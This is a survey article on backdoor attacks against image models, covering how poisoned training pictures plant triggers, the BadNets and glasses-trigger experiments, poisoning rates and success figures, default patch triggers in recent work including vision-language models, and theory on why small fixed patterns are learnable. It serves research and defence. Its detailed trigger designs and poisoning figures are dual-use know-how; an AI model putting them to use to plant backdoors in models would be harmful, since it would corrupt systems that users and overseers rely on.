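# Small, localized and static triggers in backdoor attacks on image models

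## What a backdoor trigger is and the three traits it usually has

A backdoor attack tampers with an image model so that it works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. The model then gives an answer the attacker picked in advance. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of traffic signs. The label the attacker wants is called the target label.

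*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into a network, that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if the input contains a specific trigger. By this definition, adding mislabelled photographs of one person to the training data, with no trigger on them, poisons the data but does not create a backdoor. An adversarial example also falls outside the definition, because it is a picture with a small alteration computed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. That alteration typically works on one picture alone, whereas a backdoor trigger works on almost any picture.

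Attackers can interfere in this way because the people who use a model rarely control every step of making it. Training is expensive, so many users hire an outside company or download a finished model, and many training sets consist of pictures gathered from strangers. An attacker with enough access can edit a model's weights directly, but attacks in the literature more often poison the training pictures.

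### How poisoned pictures plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of those pictures and changes their labels to the target label. Training then reduces the sum of errors over all the examples, without separating the poisoned ones from the rest. The poisoned pictures show many different subjects and have only the trigger in common, so the model can fit them by treating the trigger as evidence for the target label. The clean pictures are far more numerous, and they keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

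In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pictured a backdoored model as two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects only the trigger, joined by a last layer that overrides the classification when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a network, so they tested whether one ordinary network could learn both tasks. They used MNIST, a collection of grey 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an untampered network's, and the models failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a variant where the trigger shifted every digit to the next one up, some filters in the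 network's first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the three numbers researchers use to describe such attacks.

- The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training pictures divided by the size of the training set.
- Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test pictures that the model labels correctly.
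- The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target label.

Papers calculate the poisoning rate differently. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the training set, so a stated rate of 10% means 10 poisoned pictures in every 110. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, replaced clean pictures with poisoned ones and kept the total fixed. Clean accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a model trained without poison. The success rate, if taken literally, also counts test pictures that already belonged to the target class, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a dataset with ten equal classes.

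A high poisoning rate makes the backdoor reliable but can reduce clean accuracy, while a very low one may fail to plant the backdoor at all. Simple triggers work across a wide range of rates. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on four datasets. When 5% of the training set carried a patch trigger, which replaces the pixels in one compact region, the attack succeeded on at least 99.97% of triggered images on every dataset. At 0.3%, it still succeeded on 100% for CIFAR-10, 99.8% for CIFAR-100, 94.0% for Tiny ImageNet and 86.7% for Imagenette. A faint overlay across the whole image did somewhat worse at that low rate, with 94.8%, 88.6%, 84.2% and 73.5% in the same order. In all these cases, clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the untampered model's.

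### The stamping formula

One line of arithmetic describes how an attacker puts a patch on a picture:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the original picture, t is the pattern, x′ is the result and m is the mask, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays unchanged where the mask is 0, the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100, the pattern has 250 at the same spot and the mask value is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues noted that earlier attacks had used only mask values of 0 and 1.

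*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) lists three traits that earlier triggers generally shared. They were small, so as to be physically inconspicuous. They were localized, forming a particular shape. They were also static, so every image meant for a given label carried exactly the same trigger, with the same pixel values. The paper's own triggers, which were face filters and facial expressions, had none of these traits. Of the 16 earlier papers in its comparison table, eleven used only small triggers, three used triggers that spread over the whole image, and three varied the pattern.

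Each trait corresponds to something in the formula. A trigger is small when nearly all entries of m are zero. Its share of the image is the sum of those entries divided by the number of pixels.

A trigger is localized when its non-zero entries sit together in one compact shape. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, define a "minimum covering box" as the smallest rectangle that contains every non-zero entry. Comparing a trigger with its box gives a simple check. A solid 3 by 3 square fills its box. A trigger made of one pixel in each corner of a 32 by 32 image is smaller than the square, changing only 0.39% of the image, but it is not localized because its box is the entire image.

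A trigger is static when m and t are the same for every image with a given target label. Different target labels can have different static triggers. Published definitions differ slightly on position. Sarkar and colleagues mention only the pixel values, whereas Li and colleagues require the same appearance and position in training and in use. Position matters because a model can come to depend on it. Using a 3 by 3 square on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, Li and colleagues found that moving the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%.

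### Size by side and size by area

Papers often give a trigger's size as a percentage of either the image's side length or its area. The trigger's area is the sum of the values in its mask. For a square trigger on a square image, the share of the area is the square of the share of the side, so a trigger 10% as wide as the image covers 1% of its area.

| Trigger | Share of image width | Share of image area |
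|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel on 28 × 28 | 3.6% | 0.13% |
| Square 8% as wide and high as the image | 8% | 0.64% |
| 3 × 3 on 32 × 32 | 9.4% | 0.88% |
| 24 × 24 on 224 × 224 | 10.7% | 1.15% |
| 4 × 4 on 32 × 32 | 12.5% | 1.56% |
| 4 × 4 on 28 × 28 | 14.3% | 2.04% |
| 59 × 59 on 224 × 224 | 26.3% | 6.9% |

The 8% square is the largest that Abad and colleagues tested. They measure by side length, so doubling the stated size quadruples the number of changed pixels. Their smallest square, at 4%, covers 0.16% of the image. The last four rows come from *Neural Cleanse*, which measures by area and lists the 59 by 59 square as 7% of the image. That square covers about eleven times the share of the image that the 8% square does, even though the stated percentages are close. The label "roughly 1%" that *Neural Cleanse* gives its smaller squares is also imprecise, since the 4 by 4 patch covers 2% of a digit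 image.

A trigger that covers a small area can still change each pixel in it a great deal. Tajalli and colleagues compared several standard measures of how far a triggered image departs from the original, and found that they disagreed about patches. Measures that add up the change over all pixels can rate a small patch as a small change. The measure that records only the largest change at any single pixel rates it as a large one, because the few pixels in the patch change so much.

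### Other kinds of trigger

The main alternatives each give up at least one of the three traits.

- A blended trigger mixes a faint picture or noise pattern into the whole image.
- A warped trigger bends the image slightly, moving its pixels around.
- A sample-specific trigger is a faint perturbation that a neural network computes afresh for each image.
- An everyday-object trigger is a real thing in the scene, such as a pair of glasses.

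The blended trigger fits the stamping formula, with the same low value in every cell of the mask m. It is static, but it covers the whole image, so it is neither small nor localized. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) therefore divides static attacks into local and global ones. Warping fits the formula poorly because it shifts pixels, and no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a change that depends on the original image. A sample-specific trigger needs a new pattern t for every image.

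The difference between fixed and changing triggers also appears inside trained models. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied networks that cut an image into squares and process them layer by layer. At each layer, they averaged the difference in internal activity between triggered images and their clean originals, then added that average to the activity of clean images to test whether this set off the backdoor. It did so even in the earliest layers for patches and a blended cartoon overlay, but the effect in early layers was weaker for warped and other input-dependent triggers. The overlay covers the whole image but still behaved like a patch, which suggests that using the same trigger in every image mattered more here than the trigger's size.

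### Reasons for the three traits

Sarkar and colleagues give a purpose for only one of the traits they list, small size, which is meant to keep the trigger physically inconspicuous. Their abstract loosely groups "small" and "localized" as marks of an unnoticeable trigger, and they don't explain why the trigger uses the same pixels every time.

Even the reason they do give is open to dispute. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes the usual fixed-colour patches as conspicuous anomalies, and *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* rates whole-image overlays as subtler. The disagreement may partly depend on who is looking. A passer-by can easily overlook a small sticker on a stop sign, but anyone who opens a data file will notice a white square pasted into it.

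Another argument for small size is that a large patch would overlap the main object in the picture and lower clean accuracy, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. For a similar reason, the *Neural Cleanse* experiments placed a white square in the bottom right corner, where it would not cover faces or signs. They also used a shape and colour that would not occur naturally in the images, because a trigger that appeared in ordinary pictures would set off the backdoor by accident.

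The usual argument for static triggers is that they are easy to learn. According to *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), a model can easily link a pattern to the target label if all poisoned images share that pattern. The drawback, according to the same paper, is that the trigger must then stay highly consistent in use. The sharp drop that Li and colleagues measured after a shift of two or three pixels is an example.

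One reason to use a compact trigger is that it is easier to make. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, observed that a blended overlay requires changing the entire image at test time as well as in training. Someone standing in front of a camera may not be able to do that, but they can wear an accessory. Any digital trigger, meaning one edited into the image file, requires access to the file, and *CIS-BA* (2025) counts this as a weakness in real-world use. These are designers' rationales, not measurements of how much a trait helps.

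A physical trigger such as a sticker or a pair of glasses is convenient, but its pixels differ between photographs. Distance, angle and light change its position, size and colours, so both m and t vary from one image to the next. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on models that locate objects in a scene, includes this variation by design. Its trigger is a three-dimensional object with adjustable position, scale and viewing angle.

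## The first demonstrations and what later attacks copied

Most later work on image backdoors builds on examples from two 2017 papers. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a digit classifier and in a system that reads traffic signs. Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition with pictures of glasses. Both groups tested mostly on edited image files and then tried a real object in front of a camera. Neither paper gives design rules requiring a trigger to be small, compact and the same in every image.

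### Bright pixels on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues tested two triggers in the bottom right corner of MNIST images: the single bright pixel described earlier and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every original image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

This reason is specific to MNIST, where the digits sit in the middle of a black background. The corner of a colour photograph may contain sky, grass or a white wall, so a white mark there is not guaranteed to stand out.

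The most demanding digit attack required the model to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so the model had to both recognize the digit and detect the mark. On this simple task, a mark covering almost none of the image was enough to make the model give the attacker's label on all but 0.56% of triggered images on average. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of an untampered network.

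But the attacker in these experiments had a lot of power. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker carries out the training, and in some runs they had to change settings such as the step size before the training error settled. Someone who only contributes pictures to a dataset could not do that. Gu and colleagues also used a lot of poisoned data by later standards. They stress that the attack worked even when triggered images made up "only" 10% of the data, whereas the patch attacks by Tajalli and colleagues mostly worked at 0.3%.

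### Stickers on traffic signs

The traffic-sign experiments used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then classifies each one. The dataset held 8,612 photographs of US signs, grouped as stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues made three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was roughly the size of a Post-it note and went at the bottom of the sign. They trained a separate model for each trigger to classify stop signs bearing it as speed limits.

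| Measure | Untampered model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |

The three success rates were within four percentage points of each other, so the picture on the sticker made little difference. Because all three stickers were about the same size and in the same place on the sign, the experiment can't show whether a small trigger works better or worse than a large one.

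Gu and colleagues judged the backdoored models' average accuracy on clean images comparable to the untampered model's, but the loss was larger in the target class. The bomb model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 12 points below the untampered model's, and a user who checked each class separately might have noticed.

A second version of the attack aimed for any wrong label instead of a particular one. With the yellow square on the signs, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also tested an untampered model on the stickered signs, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. On speed-limit signs its accuracy fell more, from 88.3% to 72.6%. A sticker of this size leaves most signs readable, but it caused some of the errors by itself, and the backdoor caused the rest.

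For the real-world test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a model trained on edited images can respond to a physical trigger, but one photograph can't establish a success rate. The 95% is the model's confidence in a single answer, so it isn't comparable to the 90.3% in the table, which is a share of many images.

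Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user adapts the model to a new task. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored US model on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A Swedish model built from an untampered US model dropped only 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor survived but was much weaker than in the original model.

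Gu and colleagues explain little about why their triggers look the way they do. The closest they come is a footnote comparing their attack with the work of Evtimov and colleagues, who computed sticker patterns that make a network without a backdoor misread a stop sign. They note that a backdoor attacker can "freely choose their backdoor trigger, which could make it less noticeable". An attacker could equally use that freedom to choose a large object that looks ordinary in its surroundings. Gu and colleagues did not test whether people notice the stickers.

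### Glasses as a trigger for face recognition

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few pictures to the training set. A person might look through those pictures, so the trigger in them should be hard to see. Their dataset had around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The main target was DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network that identified 97.83% of clean test images correctly.

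"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" tested two pictures of glasses from the internet as triggers, editing either black-frame reading glasses or purple sunglasses onto faces. The two were chosen because they cover different amounts of the face, and each was tested in small, medium and large versions. With medium glasses at full opacity, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of around 90% with either pair. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%. Other glasses did not set off the backdoor, so the models had learned something more specific than the presence of glasses.

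The 57 images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but they are all labeled with one person's name. An average person in the dataset has roughly 470 images, so 57 more would make up about 11% of that person's pictures. Someone reviewing those pictures would have a good chance of seeing a poisoned one, which is one reason for an attacker to make the trigger faint.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the glasses had only 20% opacity in the training images. At test time they used full opacity, because a person wearing real glasses cannot make them transparent. For the medium purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images still gave a success rate above 90%. The black frames did far worse:

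| Faint training trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 57 | above 90% |
| Black frames, large | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black frames, medium | 115 | 22.13% |
| Any of the glasses tested | 577 | above 90% |

They estimated that the thin frames needed ten times as many poisoned images to reach the same success rate. They suggested that the link between the purple sunglasses and the target label is easier to learn because the sunglasses change more of the face around the eyes.

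The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the two pairs differ in colour and shape as well as covered area. The black frames also did about as well as the sunglasses when both were opaque in training, so covering less of the face became a serious handicap only when the training images showed the frames at a fifth of their full strength. In the stamping formula, the thin frames have few non-zero mask entries, and fading lowers each of those from 1 to 0.2. Both results would make sense if the model needs a certain amount of total change to learn from, which a trigger can supply through area or contrast. An attacker who makes a trigger both small and faint would then need more poisoned images.

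In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also introduced the first whole-image overlays, using a Hello Kitty cartoon and a picture of random noise. These again were fainter in training than at test time. With 115 poisoned images, the cartoon reached a success rate of 83.0% at 2% opacity in training and 20% at test. The noise reached 97.4% at 20% opacity in training and 50% at test. Chen and colleagues say people would find the noise harder to notice than the cartoon at the same opacity. They show example images but report no test with viewers.

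Another attack in the paper added no pattern to the images. Chen and colleagues took a photograph of one person, made five slightly noisy copies and labelled them as someone else. In all ten repetitions, the model then misidentified that photograph and every new noisy copy of it. Under the *Neural Cleanse* definition, this would count as poisoning rather than a backdoor.

### The test with five people

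For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used red-frame reading glasses and black sunglasses, neither of which appeared in the digital experiments. Five friends wore each pair and were photographed from five angles, which gave 50 images.

Chen and colleagues tested one person at a time. The five photographs of that person in one pair of glasses were the test set. They added the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses to the training data with the target label, along with between 0 and 180 digitally edited images. The test person's face therefore never appeared in the training data. They found that the attack worked well only with both the photographs and the edited images.

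The results varied from person to person. With the sunglasses, the success rate reached 100% for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, half of them photographs and half edited images. For the other three, it stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were harder to use, as in the digital experiments. After 80 poisoned images, the success rate was at least 20% for every person, so at least one of the five photographs of each person worked. Some successful photographs were taken from such extreme angles that they showed little more than the side of the glasses.

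The attack's success also depended on the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-Face, a network that others had trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer. With one person wearing reading glasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate on VGG-Face after 20 poisoned images, but fell short of 100% on DeepID after 200.

Each person has only five test photographs, so one photograph changes that person's result by 20 percentage points, and comparisons between people are rough. The test still goes well beyond the single stop sign, because it covers several faces and angles and keeps the test person out of training. Among other things, it omits changes of lighting and distance, which Wenger and others later tested with more objects.

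The need for real photographs is also relevant to the third trait, sameness. An attacker who could rely on identical pixels would need only one picture of the glasses to paste onto every face, but here the attacker had to supply real photographs of them.

### How closely the first examples match the three traits

Only the digit triggers are small, localized and static in the strict sense. They cover very few pixels, all in one corner, and look the same in every image.

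The stickers on the traffic signs were compact but not static. Gu and colleagues used the outline of each sign in the training data to place the sticker, and scaled the sticker in proportion to the sign. A nearby sign therefore had a larger sticker than a distant one, and the sticker's position in the image changed with the sign's. The researchers had no information about the signs' angles, so they could not tilt the stickers to match. The picture on the sticker stayed the same, but the mask m in the stamping formula changed from one photograph to the next.

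This variation may have changed how the network stored the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found none of the dedicated first-layer filters seen in the digit models, and suspected this was partly because the stickers varied in size and angle. They did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, much deeper in the network, that were active only when the sticker was present. They guessed that the network built up its detection of the sticker over several layers, as it would for any other object. The attack still worked on more than 90% of stop signs, even though the trigger varied in size and position.

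The glasses depart from the traits in other ways. They form one connected shape, but the large versions cover a good part of the face. Chen and colleagues reported results separately for each size, which suggests the size stayed fixed within a given attack. At least in the version with faint glasses, the opacity differed by design between training and test time, and so did the pixel values.

### Counts from three tables of earlier attacks

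Authors often call the small patch the usual trigger without counting how many attacks use it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a small block of pixels in the corner as the most common option in *DEEPSWEEP*, and Abbasi and colleagues place patches among the most widely studied triggers.

Three papers classify earlier attacks in enough detail to allow a count.

| Table | Attacks or papers | Small | Localized | Static |
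|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2020 | 16 | 11 use only small triggers | 13 not marked as spread out | 13 not marked as dynamic |
| Abad and colleagues, 2023 | 19 | 6 give a size | 6 give a location | 7 not marked as dynamic |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench* | 20 | not recorded | 7 | 13 |

The table by Sarkar and colleagues gives the strongest support for these traits. Combining its rows shows that nine of the 16 papers used only small, localized, static triggers. Two of the other seven replaced the whole image, so trigger size did not apply. The table lists Chen and colleagues as using both small and large triggers. The remaining four papers used large or changing triggers.

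That count depends on some doubtful classifications. The table's row for triggers that change in size is blank for all 16 papers, although *BadNets*, one of the 16, scaled its stickers with the signs. The table has no row for position, so the trigger used by Saha and colleagues counts as static, even though a later table by Abad and colleagues lists it as appearing at random locations. A strict definition would exclude both papers, leaving seven of 16.

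The 16 papers are not an independent sample of the field either. Siddharth Garg co-wrote *BadNets* and three of the others, and several entries are defence papers that also introduced an attack. Sarkar and colleagues compiled the table to show how their own large, changing triggers differed from earlier ones. They do not describe a systematic search, and the table stops in 2020.

Abad and colleagues report almost the opposite on whether triggers stay the same, marking 12 of 19 papers as dynamic. The word appears in the column for trigger colour, and the paper does not define it there. Their selection of papers also favours this result, because two of the three attacks they based it on use changing triggers. They first picked *BadNets*, WaNet and SSBA as representative attacks, then looked for papers that fell into one of these three groups. Only *BadNets* uses a patch, which is fixed, while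 WaNet uses a warped trigger and SSBA a sample-specific one.

Only six of the 19 papers in the same table have an entry for trigger size and location, but all six placed the trigger in a corner in at least some experiments. Their trigger sizes range from a single pixel to 25% of the image, which is too wide a range to support any claim about a standard size. The table also does not separate percentages of the side from percentages of the area.

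Wu and colleagues selected 20 attacks for a shared benchmark and ran them against 32 defences in 11,492 pairings. They classified 13 of the 20 triggers as global and 13 as static, but only five as both local and static. The benchmark does not record trigger size, so fewer than five may be small, local and static.

The tables also define static triggers differently. Wu and colleagues mark WaNet as static, while Abad and colleagues mark it as dynamic. This is because Wu and colleagues record separately whether a trigger is specific to each image, and they mark WaNet as both static and image-specific. They mark two more of their 13 static attacks, BppAttack and LIRA, the same way. The definition of a static trigger used here excludes all three, which would leave ten.

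The drop from nine in 16 to five in 20 is thus weak evidence that the traits became less common. The benchmark includes classic attacks and recent ones from leading venues, which rarely accept papers that only propose another white-square trigger. A list of new attacks therefore mostly shows how they differed from earlier ones. Papers where the trigger is not the main subject are better evidence of which trigger people use routinely.

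### Default triggers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on detection and removal usually list their test attacks in an appendix. Nine works from 2025 and 2026 each include at least one small patch that stays the same from image to image.

The most familiar version, a white 3 by 3 square in the bottom right corner, appears in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which follows common settings in the literature. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses an opaque white patch of the same size, also in a corner, in 200 backdoored copies of ResNet-18. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a patch with a random pattern, placed at a random location that stays the same for all images in a given attack.

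Some papers use larger patches or put them elsewhere. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) places a white 10 by 10 square on images only 32 pixels wide. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) uses a black square in the upper left corner as its baseline. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses a picture of a sunflower as the patch.

Researchers have also used patch triggers against vision-language models, which take in a picture and produce text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 20 by 20 pixel patches of plain colour or noise. One attack in *BackdoorVLM* (2025) combines a patch at the bottom right of the picture with a short trigger word in the text. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests six attacks, at least three of which use a patch.

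Six of the nine works give enough detail to compare sizes:

| Work | Patch | Position | Share of image area |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | White, 3 × 3 | Bottom right | 0.88% on CIFAR images |
| *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* | White, 3 × 3 | A corner | 0.88% on CIFAR-10 |
| *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* | Random pattern, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 | Random, then fixed | 0.88% on CIFAR-10, 0.61% on Tiny ImageNet |
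| *BackdoorIDS* | White, 10 × 10 | Lower right | 9.8% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Black, 12 × 12 | Upper left | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* | Plain colour or noise, 20 × 20 | Upper left | under 0.8% |

Five of the six triggers cover less than 1% of the image. The sixth covers about eleven times as much of the image as the 3 by 3 square, but it serves the same purpose as a basic patch attack. Across these papers, the triggers are more consistent in their compact shape and fixed appearance than in their size.

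Nine works cannot show how common the patch is across the whole field, and their triggers were not chosen independently. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* uses the default settings of BackdoorBox, an open-source toolbox. The sunflower comes from the code of an earlier paper. Reusing a trigger makes results easier to compare, which Wu and colleagues say is the role of classic attacks in their benchmark. But a choice made once in a toolbox can then turn up in many papers, so the popularity of the 3 by 3 square is poor evidence that anyone found it worked better than the alternatives.

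Most of the nine also test other kinds of trigger. At least seven include one that covers the whole image, often a faint overlay or a warp. The patch has become the simplest of a fairly standard set of triggers, and few recent authors rely on it alone.

The patch on that list differs from the triggers Gu and colleagues used. Papers commonly call the white square "BadNets", and both Qiu and colleagues and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describe the original attack that way. The 2017 paper, however, describes bright pixels on digits and a yellow square on traffic signs. The standard trigger combines the colour and corner position from the digit experiment with the shape of the sticker. Abbasi and colleagues summarise *BadNets* as stamping a small, consistently placed square, which leaves out the stickers that moved and grew with the signs. The trigger that later researchers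 copied is more static than the one in the original paper's most realistic experiment.

Chen and colleagues introduced blending with patterns that covered the whole image, and the Hello Kitty cartoon at 20% opacity is still a common default. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, *Robust Backdoor Removal* and *BadPatches* all use it. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, however, the attack called "Blended" is a 3 by 3 corner patch at 20% opacity. The label can therefore refer to a small, localized trigger, even though readers may take it to mean a spread-out one.

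The standard patch doesn't work equally well on every current architecture. In mixture-of-experts models, which divide an image into tiles and send only some of them to specialised parts of the network, a trigger in a discarded tile may have little effect. When te Lintelo and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training set for V-MoE, a large model of this kind, a black square in the corner succeeded on 1.6% of images. Sixteen 3 by 3 squares on the most prominent parts of the picture, which changed the same total number of pixels, raised the success rate to 84.5%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the corner square reached 98.4% and the difference almost disappeared. The comparison changes position, repetition and compactness at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

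## What theory says about learning a small, fixed pattern

A trigger can appear in less than 1% of the training images and still control the model's output, because almost no other images link it to a different label. When the model fails to give a poisoned image the target label, training adjusts the weights to raise that label's score. If the image shows a dog, the many clean images of dogs counteract the changes to weights that respond to dogs, but not the changes to weights that respond to the trigger, because they don't contain it. The changes from all the poisoned images therefore add up in the weights that detect the trigger.

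*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a small, fixed trigger "neutral" because it doesn't affect the predictions of a model trained on clean data. A poisoned model therefore learns the link between the trigger, such as a checkerboard patch in a corner of the image, and the label separately from its normal task. The traffic-sign stickers used by Gu and colleagues were only roughly neutral, since they also caused some errors in a model trained on clean data.

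### Size and sameness in a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough to show the effect of trigger size. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and outputs the target label if the score is high enough. Suppose the trigger brightens each of *k* pixels by an amount *a*, and the score must rise by *g* to overturn the correct label. The trigger raises the score by *a* times the sum of the weights on those pixels, so these weights must add up to *g*/*a*.

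Many sets of weights meet this condition, but training tends to favour small ones, often through an explicit penalty on the sum of the squared weights, called the squared norm. For a fixed total, that sum is smallest when all the weights are equal. Each weight is then g/(ka), and the squared norm is

k × (g/(ka))² = g²/(ka²).

With g = 10 and a = 1, a 9-pixel patch needs a weight of 1.11 on each pixel, for a squared norm of 11.1, while a 100-pixel patch needs a weight of 0.1 on each pixel, for a squared norm of 1.0. The small patch is harder to learn because the classifier must put a larger weight on each pixel.

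Contrast matters more than area, since doubling the contrast a reduces the squared norm as much as quadrupling the number of pixels k. A faint overlay that brightens all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 grey image by 0.1 needs a squared norm of 9.8, slightly less than the bright 9-pixel patch. The arrangement of the pixels makes no difference, so nine scattered pixels need the same squared norm as a 3 by 3 square.

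Suppose the patch can appear in any of P non-overlapping places. The classifier needs weights of g/(ka) in each, so the squared norm grows P-fold, to P × g²/(ka²). A 32 by 32 image has room for 100 non-overlapping 3 by 3 squares, which would raise the squared norm from 11.1 to 1,111. The classifier would also stop working as a trigger detector, because its weights would cover 900 of the 1,024 pixels and any bright picture would get a high score.

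A pattern can also be hard to learn if it stays in one place but its pixel values change. If the trigger brightens a set of pixels in half the poisoned images and darkens them by the same amount in the other half, no weights can raise the score for both halves.

### What the linear model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the trigger adds brightness, whereas stamping a patch replaces the original pixels. The two are the same only where the image is black, as in the corner of an MNIST image. Elsewhere, the size of the change varies from image to image even when the patch is static.

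Most image networks also differ from the linear model because they are convolutional. They slide the same small filters over the whole image, so one filter can detect the patch in all P places. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) calculated how much this helps in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, which is not about backdoors. They modelled an image as P blocks of d numbers, with a signal in one random block and noise in the others. To learn the signal, a network with separate filters for each block needs at least on the order of P × d training images, while a convolutional network needs about P + d. With 100 blocks of 9 numbers, that is 900 images against 109, ignoring constants and logarithms.

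Reusing filters thus removes most of the extra difficulty of learning a moving trigger, as long as the training images show the trigger in different positions. If the trigger always appears in the same corner, training gives the network no reason to ignore position, which is consistent with the sharp drop that Li and colleagues measured after small shifts.

Small filters also provide the best theoretical argument for a compact trigger. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, proved that convolutional networks can efficiently learn labels that depend on a short run of neighbouring inputs. A network with separate small filters did just as well on this task as one that reused the same filters, so the advantage came from looking at neighbours together. A compact patch fits inside one filter's view, unlike a scattered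 pattern. But the proof does not compare compact triggers with scattered ones, and it concerns labels that can depend on a complicated combination of values. A plain bright patch is simpler, since a network can detect it by adding up brightness.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a backdoor can exist. They assumed that there are two classes, that the learner picks any classifier from a given family that fits the training data perfectly, and that the attacker alters images without changing their true class. Their central quantity, memorization capacity, is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that classifiers in the family can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly.

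They proved that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the sets of images the attacker can produce, and impossible if it is zero. The number of poisoned images needed depends on the complexity of the family and the success rate the attacker wants. It does not depend on the number of clean images, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

For linear classifiers, spare capacity comes from directions in which the clean data never vary. If images have d pixels but vary in only s independent ways, the capacity is at least d − s. The corner pixel that is always dark in MNIST is one such direction, which helps explain why a single bright pixel was enough for Gu and colleagues. Manoj and Blum also proved that a random direction works with high probability if d is large enough compared with s. A random direction generally changes every pixel, so the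 trigger doesn't have to be localized.

Another of their results shows that a trigger can be too small for a linear classifier to learn when its weights are limited. Suppose the classifier must give each image a score of at least 1 or at most −1, depending on its label, and γ is the largest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest clean image. If the attacker moves images by at most γ and the learner limits the norm of the weights to 1/γ, no such classifier can fit a large enough poisoned dataset. The trigger must raise the score from −1 or lower to at least 1, so g is at least 2. By the formula above, the norm must then be at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit.

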